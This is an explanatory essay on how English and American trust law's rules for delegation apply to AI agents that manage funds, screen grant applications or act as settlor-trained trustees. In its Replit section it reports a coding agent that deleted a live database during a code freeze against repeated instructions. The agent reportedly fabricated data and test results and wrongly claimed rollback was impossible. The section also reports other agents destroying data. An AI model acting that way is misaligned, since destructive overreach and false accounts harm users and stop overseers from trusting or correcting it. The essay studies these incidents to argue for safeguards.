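| Cost | Does it choose which group of them bears a cost, when the principal could put it on either? | Whether today's residents pay for a new lift, or the reserve fund that later residents will need |
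| Authority | Does it appoint, remove or empower the people who make such decisions? | Who sits on the grants panel |
| Reach | Does it widen the agent's own authority or give authority to another agent? | Whether an agent that prepares payments may also approve them |

If the answer to any of these is yes, people should keep the decision.

Section 11(2) concerns the distribution of assets. The gain-or-loss test also covers taking something away, such as a job or a licence, because a loss can matter as much as a benefit. But it only protects people for whom the principal holds the power. Daniel and Priya hold the flat for Ruth's family, not for would-be tenants, so the test lets them delegate the choice of tenant to a letting agent, even though that choice decides who gets a home. A rejected tenant has to rely on other law, such as discrimination law. Without this limit, the test would reserve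 almost every decision, since even an order for printer paper leaves one supplier better off than another.

The reach test needs an exception like the one that lets a trustee's agent appoint a substitute. A coding agent may split a job among sub-agents if the principal has agreed and no sub-agent gets more authority than the original agent has.

Any decision that people keep must then meet the genuine-decision requirement. The agent can still gather facts, look for errors and carry the decision out. People can also decide many cases at once by adopting a rule, as the hardship fund did for emergency repairs.

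Trustees may delegate everything else, on conditions. They must take care when they choose an agent and settle the terms, and must then keep the arrangement under review. If something goes wrong, they must consider giving new directions or ending the appointment. For asset management, the agent must also agree to follow the policy statement. The Law Commission expected trustees to weigh the costs, benefits and risks before delegating asset management, and did not want them to delegate it as a matter of course.

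A principal can do nearly all of this with an AI agent, except get a binding agreement, because an agent that replies "yes" has not bound itself to anything. Instead, the principal has to test whether the agent follows the policy and set technical limits on what it can do if it doesn't.

### The Replit database

The four tests are about choices between people and who has authority, so they can miss other kinds of serious damage. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, which is meant to prevent any change to live systems. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the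 incident to 18 July and adds that the agent had received repeated instructions not to make changes. The agent also reportedly made up data and test results.

Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent had told Lemkin that rolling the database back would not work, but he recovered the data.

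Under the four tests, Lemkin could have delegated the deletion of the data. He seems to have held it for his own business, and if so, he may delegate what he likes under the threshold question. If a charity held such records for its members, deleting them would still be an administrative act, because it would not involve choosing between members, moving a cost from one group to another or appointing anyone. The reach test would not rule it out either. Replit's agent went beyond its instructions, but the reach test concerns what a principal may authorise, and Lemkin had not authorised the deletion. Yet no sensible charity would let an agent delete its membership records without a check.

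The trustee's duty of care may already fill this gap. Trustees must use reasonable care and skill in the circumstances, and the standard is higher for professionals. In an 1840s case described by the Law Commission, a trustee left Exchequer bills, a form of government debt, with brokers who had absolute power to dispose of them. A broker misapplied the bills, and the court held the trustee liable. A coding agent that can delete the live database while it works on a test version similarly has more power than it needs. Nolan reports that Replit later separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan without touching live code. A careful trustee might have asked for terms like these at the outset.

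The duty of care is vague, though, and courts usually apply it after the damage, when compensation may not make up for lost records. A principal who is not a trustee may not owe the duty at all. One consequence of the duty is therefore worth stating as a further condition of delegation: before an agent does something the principal cannot undo, the action must pass a check outside the agent's control.

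That check does not have to be a person. Human testers missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, so a locked database is probably safer than a reviewer with an "approve" button. This is also why reversibility works better as a condition than as a fifth test. The four tests reserve decisions that need human judgement about other people's claims, or about who should have the power to judge those claims, while a reliable safeguard can usually stop a mistaken deletion without such judgement.

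Principals must also find out for themselves what they can undo. Replit's agent wrongly ruled out a recovery, but wrongly assuming that one is possible is more dangerous. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 had confused a live environment with a test one and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data. A company that relies on backups should try restoring from them before it gives an agent the power to delete anything, because it may have no time to intervene once the agent starts deleting. In the incident TechRadar covered in *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Claude Code allegedly deleted more than 460 files a second.

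Long tasks also need checks along the way, and Li and colleagues give a formula for how far apart these can be. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that all earlier steps were correct, then a run of L steps is entirely correct with probability at least p^L. To keep that probability at or above a target τ, the principal can allow at most ln τ / ln p steps between checks, rounded down. With p = 0.95, that is 13 steps for a target of 0.5 and 2 steps for a target of 0.9. With p = 0.999, a target of 0.9 allows 105 steps. The formula treats every step alike, so a deletion could fall between two checks. Li and colleagues therefore also want a check before any serious irreversible action.

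### Stakes, verification and supervision

Recent proposals for AI agents base the boundary on other features of the task. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) sorts actions into those an agent may take alone, those it may only propose and those it may never take. The forbidden actions include irreversible, high-stakes changes.

Arora and colleagues' main example is a set of agents that prepares patients to leave hospital. The agents may read a patient's chart and compare medication lists on their own, and they may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve. They may not sign the discharge order, send the instructions to the patient or change a standing medication order. The researchers consulted two experienced practitioners while developing the scheme but have not yet tested it on working systems.

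A criterion based on stakes catches some dangers that the four tests miss. Changing a patient's medication on purely medical grounds can be dangerous, but it does not set one patient's claim against another's, and doctors have standards for judging whether the change was right. Under the reasoning behind the trust-law line, it therefore looks more like investment than distribution. The gain-or-loss test, read literally, would still keep the decision from an AI agent, because the patient gains or loses by it. That test fits badly where a power serves one person at a time. It fits much better when a hospital sends one patient home early to free a bed for another, because the hospital is then distributing beds.

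Stakes are a poor guide to who should decide, because the answer depends on whose stakes are counted. A £300 grant is a small sum to the company but may pay for a month's food for the applicant. A company that sorted decisions by how much it could lose would keep decisions about investments and delegate decisions about grants, which is nearly the reverse of the line trust law draws. Stakes are more useful for deciding how much care to take.

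Reversibility has a similar weakness as a general criterion. The fund can reverse a refusal by paying later, but Tom needs his money by the start of term, and an applicant who never learns why the fund refused her may not ask again.

Li and colleagues come closer to trust law. They grade a task by how far people can verify the output, how long and irreversible the chain of actions is, how contested the goal is, and how much formal accountability the decision carries. When the task is to set a goal, the agent may analyse and advise, but the principal keeps the authority to set and revise it. Goals are often contested because no agreed standard settles them, which is also why distributions are hard to review.

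The main difference is in routine sorting. Li and colleagues list risk screening and content triage among the tasks that an organisation can audit by checking samples. But an auditor checking a sample of rejected grant applications can't tell which rejections were right if the trustees have never settled what makes an application deserving. Li and colleagues could reply that such screening also involves a contested goal, since they allow one task to fall into several categories. The principal would then have to set the goal first, much as the trustees would have to adopt a rule.

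Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* bases legitimate delegation on the user's ability to supervise. Delegation is legitimate if the user has authorised it and set its limits, can follow what the agent did and why, can interrupt or revise its work, and keeps the practical skills needed to judge it. The skills condition has no clear equivalent in trust law and is a useful addition. Trustees who leave investment to a manager for twenty years may lose the ability to tell whether the manager is any good, which would make their reviews a formality. They could guard against this by working through a few investment decisions themselves each year.

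But Mateescu's conditions protect the user, and the people who most need protection are often somebody else. A skilled trustee could authorise, follow and interrupt an agent that chooses between the grandchildren, and so meet every condition. The grandchildren would still not get the judgement that Ruth arranged for them. (Administrative law, which governs when officials may act through others, is a further model for bodies that serve the public.)

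### If the AI would distribute more fairly

Competence is perhaps the most appealing criterion, since it would give each job to whoever does it better. Trust law largely follows it for administrative functions, and trustees risk liability if they use an agent for work outside its competence. The Law Commission mentions trustees who were held liable for employing a London surveyor to value land in Broadstairs, on the Kent coast.

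It is not obvious why distribution should be different. The hardship fund's agent might read all 240 files in full and give the same award to people in the same position, while Elena might skim and unconsciously favour applicants who write well. If the agent would treat applicants better, keeping the decision for Elena seems to put a formality ahead of their interests. The Law Commission made this kind of argument against the old ban on delegating investment. Adding a human check may not help either. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two working alone.

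Part of the objection disappears because some of what "more fairly" means is measurable. An auditor can count how often Elena and the agent each misread a file or treat like cases differently, and the criteria already allow an agent to help her avoid such mistakes. If the trustees can state fully what a fair award is, they can adopt that as a rule and let the agent apply it.

That leaves choices where there is no agreed measure for ranking the claims, such as one family's rent against another's funeral costs. Researchers need a measure of performance to find that AI outperforms people. Without one, anyone who says the agent chooses better prefers its weighting of rent and funerals to Elena's, and the fund still needs someone with the authority to adopt that weighting.

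This reply has limits, because people can sometimes recognise a fair result without being able to write the rule for it. If past applicants read a hundred anonymous cases and consistently preferred the agent's awards to the trustees', their agreement would be a standard of a sort, as the valuers' principles were. That would weaken the case for keeping the decision with Elena.

Being better at a decision does not give anyone the right to make it. Ruth's neighbour may be wiser than Daniel but cannot give away Ruth's money. The criteria allow the people who conferred a power to permit its delegation. A settlor can do this in a will, and a legislature can do it by amending a statute. Trustees should not hand the work over on their own judgment that the agent is better, because they have an interest in being rid of it.

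Whoever gives that permission also has a reason for caution. Different trustees tend to make different mistakes, but if a thousand hardship funds used the same model, and it gave too little weight to the needs of people who care for sick relatives, carers would lose out at all of them. Without an outside standard, it might take years for anyone to notice.

The objection is hardest to answer where human decision-making has broken down. If a fund has so few trustees that applicants wait a year, a careful human decision may come too late to help. The trustees can first write rules for more of the work and keep only the hard cases, as Elena's fund did. If applicants still wait a year, the criteria serve them badly, and the trustees should ask whoever gave them the power for permission to delegate more of it.

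## An AI agent that invests a fund

Trustees may delegate investment, so an AI agent that manages a portfolio should be an easy case. Suppose Daniel and Priya give an agent access to the trust's brokerage account. It reads companies' financial statements and market news, decides what to buy and sell, and places the orders without asking them.

The *Trustee Act 2000* allows a human fund manager to do all of this for a trust, on certain conditions. Trustees can adapt most of those conditions to an AI agent, but two difficulties remain. The choice of investments can move money from one beneficiary to another, and the Act was written for a manager who is a person the trustees can sue.

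### The conditions on delegation

Trustees may choose almost anyone as their agent, including one of themselves, but section 12 rules out a beneficiary. For an AI agent, that rule should also mean that no beneficiary controls its instructions. If Martin set up the software and still has the administrator's password, he can change the investments to favour himself.

Section 12 also requires two agents with the same function to exercise it jointly. Two AI agents with separate access to one account could break this rule, for instance if each tries to spend the same £20,000. The trustees should give the job to one of them or require both to approve every trade. A second manager may not spread the risk either. Brown, in *Artificial intelligence & Trusts and Trustees*, repeats a warning that models which use similar data may make similar decisions, so two managers who run the same model may make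 the same trades at the same time.

Under section 13, an agent takes on the specific duties attached to its function. An investment manager must consider whether each investment suits the trust and whether the fund is diversified enough. The *Trustee Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* add that human agents also owe the trustees a duty of care under ordinary agency law. Software owes nobody a duty, so the trustees have to turn these duties into limits on the software, such as a maximum of 5% of the fund in any one company.

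Unless Ruth's will says otherwise, the trustees must still consult Martin about the flat themselves, as far as practicable, and they may not appoint an agent on terms that prevent this. An AI agent with power to sell the flat would have to wait while they spoke to him, even if a good offer was about to expire.

Section 14 enacts the Law Commission's proposal to allow terms that let an agent appoint a substitute, limit its liability or act despite a conflict of interest only where they are reasonably necessary. According to the *Explanatory Notes*, Parliament allowed such terms because fund managers' standard contracts generally limited their liability and let them act despite conflicts. Few trustees could have hired a fund manager if section 14 had banned these terms.

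A software update can replace an AI manager with a substitute. If Daniel and Priya tested an agent for three months and the supplier then replaces the model behind it, they have a manager they did not choose. They should be able to keep the old model until they have tested the new one.

The supplier has a conflict of interest if it earns more when the agent trades often or buys certain products. *Individual trustee delegates to financial institution the job of taking custody*, which includes an extract from the American handbook *Loring and Rounds* (2025), describes a bank that offers a trustee lower fees for investing in an affiliate's products. If the trustee takes the discount personally and the portfolio does badly, the beneficiaries may claim that the loss resulted from self-dealing. A cheaper AI subscription on the same terms would raise the same problem. The trustees should find out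 what the supplier earns from the agent's trades, and block the agent from buying the supplier's own products unless there is a good reason to hold them.

Under section 15, the agent's agreement to follow the policy statement must be in writing and cover any later version. Since software can't make a binding agreement, the trustees need controls outside the agent, such as a brokerage account that rejects orders beyond set limits. They also need to make sure the agent has the latest version, or it could buy tobacco shares after they have ruled them out.

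Section 22, which requires trustees to review the arrangement and step in where needed, sets no timetable. Quarterly meetings may be enough for a manager who changes a few holdings a month, but an AI agent could replace the whole portfolio in a morning. The agent needs daily automatic checks that alert the trustees, as well as the trustees' own periodic review.

To revoke an AI agent's authority, the trustees must cut off its access to the account and cancel its outstanding orders. They also need someone ready to manage the portfolio the next day.

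### How investment choices become distribution

Martin receives the income from Ruth's trust and the grandchildren share what remains, so an agent's choice of investments can favour one side by hundreds of thousands of pounds.

Suppose the fund is £1,000,000 and returns 6% a year before tax and costs. The agent could choose a portfolio with 4% income and 2% growth, or one with 1% income and 5% growth.

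| | 4% income, 2% growth | 1% income, 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Total return each year | 6% | 6% |
| Paid to Martin over ten years | About £438,000 | About £126,000 |
| Left in the fund after ten years | £1.22 million | £1.63 million |

If a fund starts at C, pays out a fraction y of its value each year and still grows by a fraction g, it will be worth C(1 + g)^n after n years and will have paid out a total of yC((1 + g)^n − 1)/g.

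The second portfolio gives Martin about £312,000 less and leaves about £410,000 more for the grandchildren. Their gain is larger than his loss because money left in the fund earns further returns. Trustees who checked only the total return would see 6% for both portfolios and conclude that the agent had done equally well. An agent told to aim for the highest total return might choose the second portfolio because it expected growth shares to do slightly better, even though nobody had decided that Martin should get less.

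The policy statement can prevent this. The Act does not require the statement to fix the balance between income and growth, but trustees who use an AI agent should always fix it, and as a number. A phrase such as "a reasonable balance" might allow an annual income of anything from 1% to 4% of the fund. If the statement instead requires between 2.5% and 3%, Martin receives between about £293,000 and £344,000 over the ten years, assuming the same total return. The agent's choices can then change his income by about £51,000, rather than £312,000.

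If dividends fall across the market, an agent that must keep income within a set range might buy risky bonds to do so. The policy statement should therefore limit how much risk the agent may take and require it to report a shortfall if it can't reach the required income safely.

The policy statement must also require the agent to hold enough cash, or investments that are easy to sell, to cover the payments the trustees may want to make. If the agent puts everything into funds that take a year to cash in, Daniel and Priya can't pay Tom his £9,000 by the start of term, even if they have decided to. If the agent's running costs could come out of either income or capital, the trustees must decide which, because that decision is a reserved function.

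Ruth could have avoided most of the problem by leaving Martin 3% of the fund's value each year instead of its income. With a 6% return, he would receive about £344,000 over ten years whichever shares the agent bought, and the agent could look for the best total return at an acceptable risk. Daniel and Priya can't rewrite her will, so they have to rely on the policy statement.

### Approving rules instead of trades

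If the agent makes 200 trades a month, Daniel and Priya can't consider each one properly. If they had to approve every order, they would probably do it without much attention, as people do with other permission prompts. A policy statement lets them approve a rule once and leave the trades to the agent.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents in general. A "delegation envelope" is the set of actions a principal has approved in advance. An action falls inside the envelope if it fits the task, rests on permitted evidence, follows a permitted method and lies within the agent's authority. The agent acts alone inside the envelope and asks at the boundary. Outside it, the agent must refer the matter to someone with authority or do nothing.

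Often the agent can't be sure that an action meets all four conditions. Armesto and Kolb would let it proceed only if the probability that they all hold is at least α(R), a threshold that never falls as the action's severity R rises. A small purchase of government bonds would need less certainty than the sale of a tenth of the portfolio. The proposal is a conceptual framework, and its effect on real deployments is still a hypothesis.

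For Ruth's trust, the envelope might let the agent trade listed shares and bonds in orders of up to £20,000. It would have to ask before placing a larger order, and it could not borrow money or sell the flat.

Limits on single trades are not enough, though. Armesto and Kolb point out that an institution may permit two steps separately but forbid them together, as when it bars one person from both drafting and approving a payment. Similarly, trades that are each acceptable can do harm together. Suppose the whole £1,000,000 is in shares that pay 4%, and the agent moves it, £20,000 at a time, into shares that pay 1%. Each switch cuts Martin's income by £600 a year, which the trustees might not notice. After fifty switches his income has fallen from £40,000 to £10,000, although every order was within the limit. The income range therefore has to apply to the whole portfolio.

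The wording of the rules can also change what the agent does. To test this, the trustees could write the same policy in two ways and offer the agent the same 200 possible trades under each. Suppose it accepts 100 under the first wording and 90 under the second, with 85 in common. It has then accepted 105 different trades, 20 of them under only one wording. Its score on the stability measure that Armesto and Kolb suggest is 1 − 20/105, or about 0.81, where 1 would mean that the wording made no difference. If those 20 trades matter, the trustees should replace the vague term with a number.

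Daniel and Priya must choose the income range themselves. The agent can calculate what each range would mean for Martin and the grandchildren. But if it drafts the policy statement and they sign without considering other ranges, they repeat the trustees' mistake in *Turner v Turner*.

### The American test of prudence

In the United States, a model law called the Uniform Prudent Investor Act (section 9) lets trustees delegate an investment or management task if a careful trustee with similar skills could properly do so in their position. They must take reasonable care to select the agent, set the terms and review its work. Neither this Act nor another model law, the Uniform Trust Code (section 807), contains a list of reserved functions like the English one.

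*Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law* (Langbein, 1994) makes the best-known case for this approach. Langbein, who was also the reporter for the committee that drafted the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, considered the possible reasons for a ban on delegation and found that none justified applying it to investment. A ban stops trustees from effectively resigning without a court's permission by handing over the entire trust, but a trustee who hires a fund manager has not resigned. Settlors almost never make a trust depend on one person's skill at picking shares. A ban could also keep the trust from paying twice, once to the trustee and once to the manager, but trustees already have a duty to keep costs reasonable.

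When trusts mostly held family land, trustees had little to manage, but running a portfolio of securities had become "as demanding a specialty as stomach surgery or nuclear engineering". American trustees, like English ones, often paid for advice and routinely followed it, so the argument in court was about whether they had really exercised independent judgement. Langbein thought it more useful to ask whether trustees had chosen, instructed and monitored their investment manager with care.

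Much of this applies to AI. A trustee who approves every trade an agent suggests adds little, and would do better to spend the time setting the agent's instructions and reviewing its results. But the argument depends on the manager being better at investing than the trustee, which is hard to establish for a new AI agent. Palkowski, in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, suggests that trustees look at a system's past performance, data, methods and risk controls, and warns that because the system is opaque, they may find it hard to prove they chose it prudently.

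If a supplier shows how its agent would have invested between 2015 and 2025, the results may overstate the agent's skill, because the underlying model may have learned from its training data which companies did well in those years. Results from after the model's training ended are better evidence, though there may be only a few months of them. Suppliers may also exaggerate what their AI does, and Brown lists this "AI washing" among the risks to investors.

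Trustees can also fail the prudence test by refusing to delegate. Langbein reports that under the American Law Institute's restatement of trust law (1992), an imprudent failure to delegate may be an abuse of discretion. If AI agents prove clearly better and cheaper than human managers, some American trustees may have to explain why they did not use one.

For anyone deploying an AI agent, the test of prudence works best after the English line has identified which functions to keep. The test can adapt as the evidence improves, but it gives trustees little guidance while few others have tried the technology. It also helps little with distribution, because there is no agreed measure of success by which to judge an agent's skill.

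### Agent or tool?

Section 11 lets trustees appoint "any person" as their agent. That includes a company but not software, so Daniel and Priya do not appoint an agent under the Act just by subscribing to an AI system. Brown notes that section 5 also uses the word "person". That section requires trustees to take proper advice before they invest, unless they reasonably conclude that they don't need it. The advice must come from a person, so an AI agent's recommendation does not satisfy the duty.

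The alternative is to treat the AI agent as a tool, so that its trades count as the trustees' own. This is convincing for simple software. If the trustees set a computer to sell a share when its price drops below £5, they have made the decision and the computer carries it out. It is less convincing when the agent compares 200 companies and chooses which shares to buy. The wording of the Act does not settle this case, so a court might say that the trustees decided by adopting a detailed policy, or that they left their decisions to something the Act gave them no power to appoint.

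The distinction matters most when the trust loses money. Suppose the agent misreads a company's accounts and loses £50,000. If a human fund manager had made this mistake, section 23 would protect Daniel and Priya as long as they had taken proper care in appointing the manager and reviewing the work. The trust could claim the £50,000 from the manager if the mistake was careless.

Section 23 covers only agents, nominees and custodians, so it does not appear to protect trustees who use software as a tool. They would have to show that they took reasonable care over the investment itself, which would be difficult if neither of them looked at it. If they succeeded, the trust would bear the loss, except for anything it could recover from the supplier under the software licence.

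Section 24, which keeps an improper appointment valid, also refers to authorising "a person". The trades would probably still bind the trustees, because the orders came through their account with their permission.

Palkowski argues that an AI system could count as an agent in the United States, where the Uniform Prudent Investor Act does not define "agent" and the courts focus on how carefully the trustee delegated. But Palkowski also calls AI a "tool" that leaves the trustee responsible, and the two descriptions have different consequences.

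If the AI system is an agent, a trustee who delegates to it prudently is not liable for what it does. In exchange, the Act makes the agent owe the trust a duty of reasonable care and, by accepting the work, submit to the jurisdiction of the state's courts. An AI system cannot owe a duty or submit to a court's jurisdiction, so the trustee would be released and no one would be liable instead.

The *Loring and Rounds* extract criticises the release even for human agents, because if the agent can't pay, the beneficiaries bear the loss although they had no part in choosing the agent. An AI agent can never pay, so treating it as a tool seems the better reading. The trustee then at least remains answerable for the investments.

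The simplest solution is to appoint an investment firm that uses AI and takes responsibility for it. The firm is a legal person, so it can sign the agreement and the trust can sue it. Brown thinks that trustees who consult such a firm still discharge their duties. But they should read its liability clause closely. If the firm limits its liability to one year's fees of £5,000, the trust recovers only a tenth of the £50,000 loss.

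### AI in pension schemes

Pension schemes best show how trustees use AI. The Pensions Act 1995 sets separate rules for delegating their investments, and pension trustees can't exclude their duty of care when they invest.

AI is in use throughout the British pensions sector, according to an industry survey cited in *AI in pensions* (Sibthorpe, 2026), and 69% of respondents expected it to play a part in up to half of services. In a survey of 61 schemes by the consultancy Aon, 76% reported some use by trustees, according to an announcement reproduced in *The Pensions Regulator takes on artificial intelligence with its own* (Tapper, 2026).

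These figures cover any use of AI, including minor ones. The Pensions Regulator, which oversees British workplace pensions, published its *AI plan* in May 2026. The plan mentions using AI to answer members' questions, automate routine tasks and detect fraud. It says that AI could greatly improve how schemes invest, but none of its examples is an agent that trades on its own. It calls the effects of AI agents on pensions "highly uncertain".

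The Pensions Regulator expects trustees to know where and how their scheme uses AI, including through the firms they hire. Trustees should make clear who is accountable for it, test it before and after it goes into use, and check that their providers have similar controls. They remain accountable for decisions and outcomes even when they delegate the work. This accountability to the regulator does not determine whether a careful trustee must repay a loss.

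Many trustees may not know enough to meet these expectations. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns in *Pensions Regulator AI plan* (2026) that existing contracts with providers may contain little or nothing about AI. Trustees who hired a human fund manager five years ago could now have an AI agent choosing their investments without their agreement. Addleshaw Goddard suggests a clause requiring providers to keep trustees informed. For investment, trustees could go further and require the manager to ask them before letting AI trade unaided.

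The regulator followed the plan with detailed guidance in October 2026. Aon's Paul McGlone said that no scheme could yet claim to do everything the guidance suggested, according to Actuarial Post's *Responses to TPRs AI guidance*. In November, an industry group convened by the regulator added a practical guide (Professional Pensions, *TPR-convened working group sets out practical guide to AI for trustees*, 2026).

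One of the October principles is that AI should "support, not replace, trustee judgement". This sounds stricter than trust law on investment, which has let trustees replace their own judgement with a fund manager's since 2000. But the principle could be too weak for decisions about distribution. Pension trustees often decide which relatives receive a lump sum when a member dies, and an AI system that supports them by recommending one relative may in practice make the decision.

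### Verdict on the investment agent

Daniel and Priya may let an AI agent invest the savings, preferably through a firm that is responsible for the agent's mistakes. They should set the income range, choose how to charge costs and approve any increase in the agent's authority.

The gain-or-loss test is hard to apply here. Read literally, it would reserve almost every trade to the trustees, since any investment can make the beneficiaries richer or poorer. Even if it covers only choices that favour one beneficiary over another, it still includes every choice between a share that pays dividends and one that does not. The test sets no limit on how large a shift between beneficiaries is acceptable as a side effect of investing, so the trustees have to decide. A range that leaves £51,000 of Martin's income up to the agent may be acceptable on a fund of £1,000,000, but a trustee whose beneficiary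 lives on that income might want a narrower one.

The criteria also don't cover who pays for mistakes. An AI agent could keep to the income range, stay within its authority and still lose half the fund through careless trades. Trust law could let trustees delegate investment partly because a human manager owes a duty of care and may have assets or insurance to pay a claim. Before trustees delegate investment to an AI agent, they should establish who would compensate the trust for the agent's mistakes, and up to what amount.

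## An AI that decides which family members a trust pays

Daniel and Priya may leave the trust's investments to an agent, but they must decide themselves which of Ruth's grandchildren to pay, unless her will allows otherwise. Some American lawyers have proposed giving this kind of decision to an AI trained to decide as the settlor would have. If that worked, Ruth's preferences could still determine who gets her money long after her death.

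### Settlor-trained AI

The idea predates modern language models. In *The Virtual Clone Trustee*, a 2012 article in the American magazine Trusts & Estates, Avi Kestenbaum and co-authors imagined a clone of the client who shared all the client's values and could serve as trustee forever. According to Blum's *Alternatives to the Virtual Clone Trustee*, they planned for lawyers to gather data from personality tests, such as the Rorschach inkblot test, and from watching the client's daily behaviour. Software would then predict the client's decisions.

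In May 2025 the same magazine published a new version by Stephen Murphy and David Hirsch, partners at the law firm McGuireWoods. Murphy (2025) summarised their paper that September in the podcast *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* Their "settlor-trained" AI would learn from the settlor's emails, texts, social media posts, journals and answers to hypothetical questions.

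Murphy says a trust could include the AI "in a formal or informal way". The podcast doesn't define these terms, but the structures it describes suggest a distinction. In an informal version, human trustees ask the AI what the settlor would have wanted and then decide for themselves. In a formal version, the trust's documents give the AI's answer legal force.

Software can't be a trustee, so for the formal version Murphy and Hirsch suggest appointing a limited liability company as trustee. A human manages the company, but its operating agreement requires the manager to follow the AI's directions. Other versions make the AI a protector, which oversees the trustees, or have it share power with human co-trustees.

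The manager is supposed to catch the AI's errors but also has a duty to obey it, and the two are hard to reconcile. If the manager may refuse any payment that seems unwise, the AI is only an adviser, but if the manager may stop only obvious mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong person, the AI decides who gets what. The operating agreement would have to define when the manager may refuse a payment.

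The manager also needs enough time to supervise each account. The law firm ZwillGen warns that one person might nominally supervise 10,000 AI-managed accounts. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year would have twelve minutes a year for each account.

### A request for £50,000

Suppose Tom has finished university and asks the trustees for £50,000 to open a bicycle shop. His sister Nina asks for the £38,000 she owes for private treatment after a spinal injury. Daniel and Priya have £400,000 in savings, which earn 3% a year for Martin. They have decided not to cut his income by more than £1,800 a year, so they can pay out at most £60,000. The two requests total £88,000.

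An AI trained on Ruth's papers could take part at four stages.

| Stage | What the AI does | May the trustees delegate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Reads Tom's business plan and Nina's invoices, and asks for missing papers | Yes |
| Calculating | Works out what each payment would cost Martin | Yes |
| Recommending | Proposes £45,000 for Tom and £15,000 for Nina | Only as advice |
| Deciding | Settles who receives how much | No, unless Ruth's will allows it |

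An AI could do the first stage better than many trustees. *Ashley Dawson-Damer v Grampian Trust Company Ltd and another (The Bahamas)* (Burrows and Rose, 2025) describes a trustee that moved about 98% of a family trust's assets into new trusts that excluded one beneficiary, Ashley. The trustee did not consult her, and the trial judge found that it had relied on old information from people known to be hostile to her, who had relied on newspaper reports. An agent that wrote to every beneficiary once a year would have given the trustee better information.

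The second stage is small because neither Tom nor Nina is entitled to any capital while Martin is alive. They are entitled only to have the trustees consider them. The AI can calculate Martin's income and the tax on a payment. If Ruth had left each grandchild a fixed third at 25, the AI could also have calculated their shares, leaving little to decide.

At the third stage, suppose the AI favours Tom because Ruth's emails praise people who start businesses, and because she once refused to help a cousin pay for surgery. Daniel remembers that the cousin's surgery was cosmetic, which the emails don't mention. He and Priya consider the AI's advice but decide for themselves to pay all of Nina's bills and give Tom £22,000.

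In the company version, the manager would have had to pay Tom the £45,000 unless the operating agreement treated the misunderstanding about the surgery as an error. The manager, who never met Ruth's cousin, would probably not have noticed the misunderstanding.

### What Ruth would have wanted

An English settlor can already guide trustees after death by leaving a letter of wishes, which asks them to take certain things into account but does not bind them. In *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor* (2008), Mr Justice Briggs explained that such letters had spread alongside discretionary trusts. The settlor can tell the trustees things that would hurt the family if they appeared in the trust deed, and the trustees stay free to respond to changes the settlor could not foresee.

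Murphy and Hirsch compare their AI to a "living letter of wishes". The comparison works for the informal version, except that a letter records what Ruth asked for, while the AI's recommendation about Nina's injury, which happened after Ruth died, is a prediction of what she would have asked for. Briggs left open whether even a later letter from a living settlor has the same status as one written when the trust began, and the settlor didn't write the prediction at all.

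Ruth could test the AI's predictions while she was alive. She might answer 200 hypothetical requests, train the AI on 150 of her answers and see how often it predicted the other 50. A good score would show that the AI could predict how Ruth would answer similar requests at the time. It would be much weaker evidence of how she would answer a request thirty years later. Joseph Pulitzer, one of Murphy's examples, told his family to preserve his newspaper, The World, for motives higher than profit, and after his death it lost money. An AI trained on his papers might have had plenty of evidence that he loved the newspaper but very little about how much money he would have been willing to lose to keep it.

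The predictions also depend on their training data. In Ashley's case, the trustee relied on a memorandum about the purpose of the trust. A solicitor had written it months after the settlor, a company, decided how to divide the assets, and both sides eventually accepted that it was not the settlor's document. By the time of the trial, all three of the company's former directors were dead. An AI trained on that memorandum would have presented the solicitor's view as the settlor's, and the trustees might never have found out.

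Even a perfect prediction of what Ruth would have done would not settle the matter under English law. According to a summary by Wilberforce Chambers, Lord Walker said in *Pitt v Holt* that the settlor's wishes are always relevant, but that a decision is open to serious question if those wishes displace the trustees' independent judgement. Ruth gave Daniel and Priya discretion, so they have to judge for themselves what they should do for her grandchildren, treating her wishes as only one consideration.

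Confidentiality is also a practical problem. If Ruth had written in a private letter of wishes that Nina could not be trusted with money, the trustees could keep the letter in their file. An AI trained on the same remark might repeat it to anyone who asked the right question. Only the trustees should have access to the AI, and they should assume that a court may read its records. Trustees do not normally have to tell beneficiaries the reasons for a discretionary decision, but confidentiality carries little weight in a lawsuit where the records are relevant.

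### Reyes, Li and Brown on AI trustees

The lawyer Anselmo Reyes is the most optimistic about AI trustees. His *Trust Law and AI* (2024) argues that an AI could be an acceptable trustee and rejects the view that AI is unsuited to discretionary trusts. According to Lim and Morgan's *Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*, Reyes answers the objection that nobody can sue an AI by saying he would allow claims against the trust property, much as shipping law allows claims against a ship itself.

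That might work for a builder whose bill the AI trustee had not paid, but it works badly for Nina. If the AI wrongly gave Tom £45,000, any compensation for her would come from the same fund, at the expense of Martin and the other grandchildren, rather than from a trustee's own money.

Reyes would also have human protectors assist the AI. The protection they offer depends on their powers. In a 2026 appeal from Bermuda, the Privy Council considered two views of the role of a protector whose consent the trustees needed. On the narrow view, the protector checks only that reasonable, properly informed trustees could make the decision. On the wider view, the protector judges the decision's merits. The court preferred the wider view unless the trust deed provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Guardian or governor*.

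If the protector had the narrow role, an AI trustee would still make the real choice, because reasonable trustees could divide £60,000 between Tom and Nina in many ways. A protector with the wider role could refuse a division that seemed wrong, so a person would judge every payment before it went out. But the protector could not propose a different division. If they blocked the £45,000 for Tom, Nina would still have to wait for the AI to suggest more for her. After the ruling, a court can still override an irrational refusal or break a deadlock, according to Appleby's *Privy Council decision in X Trusts*.

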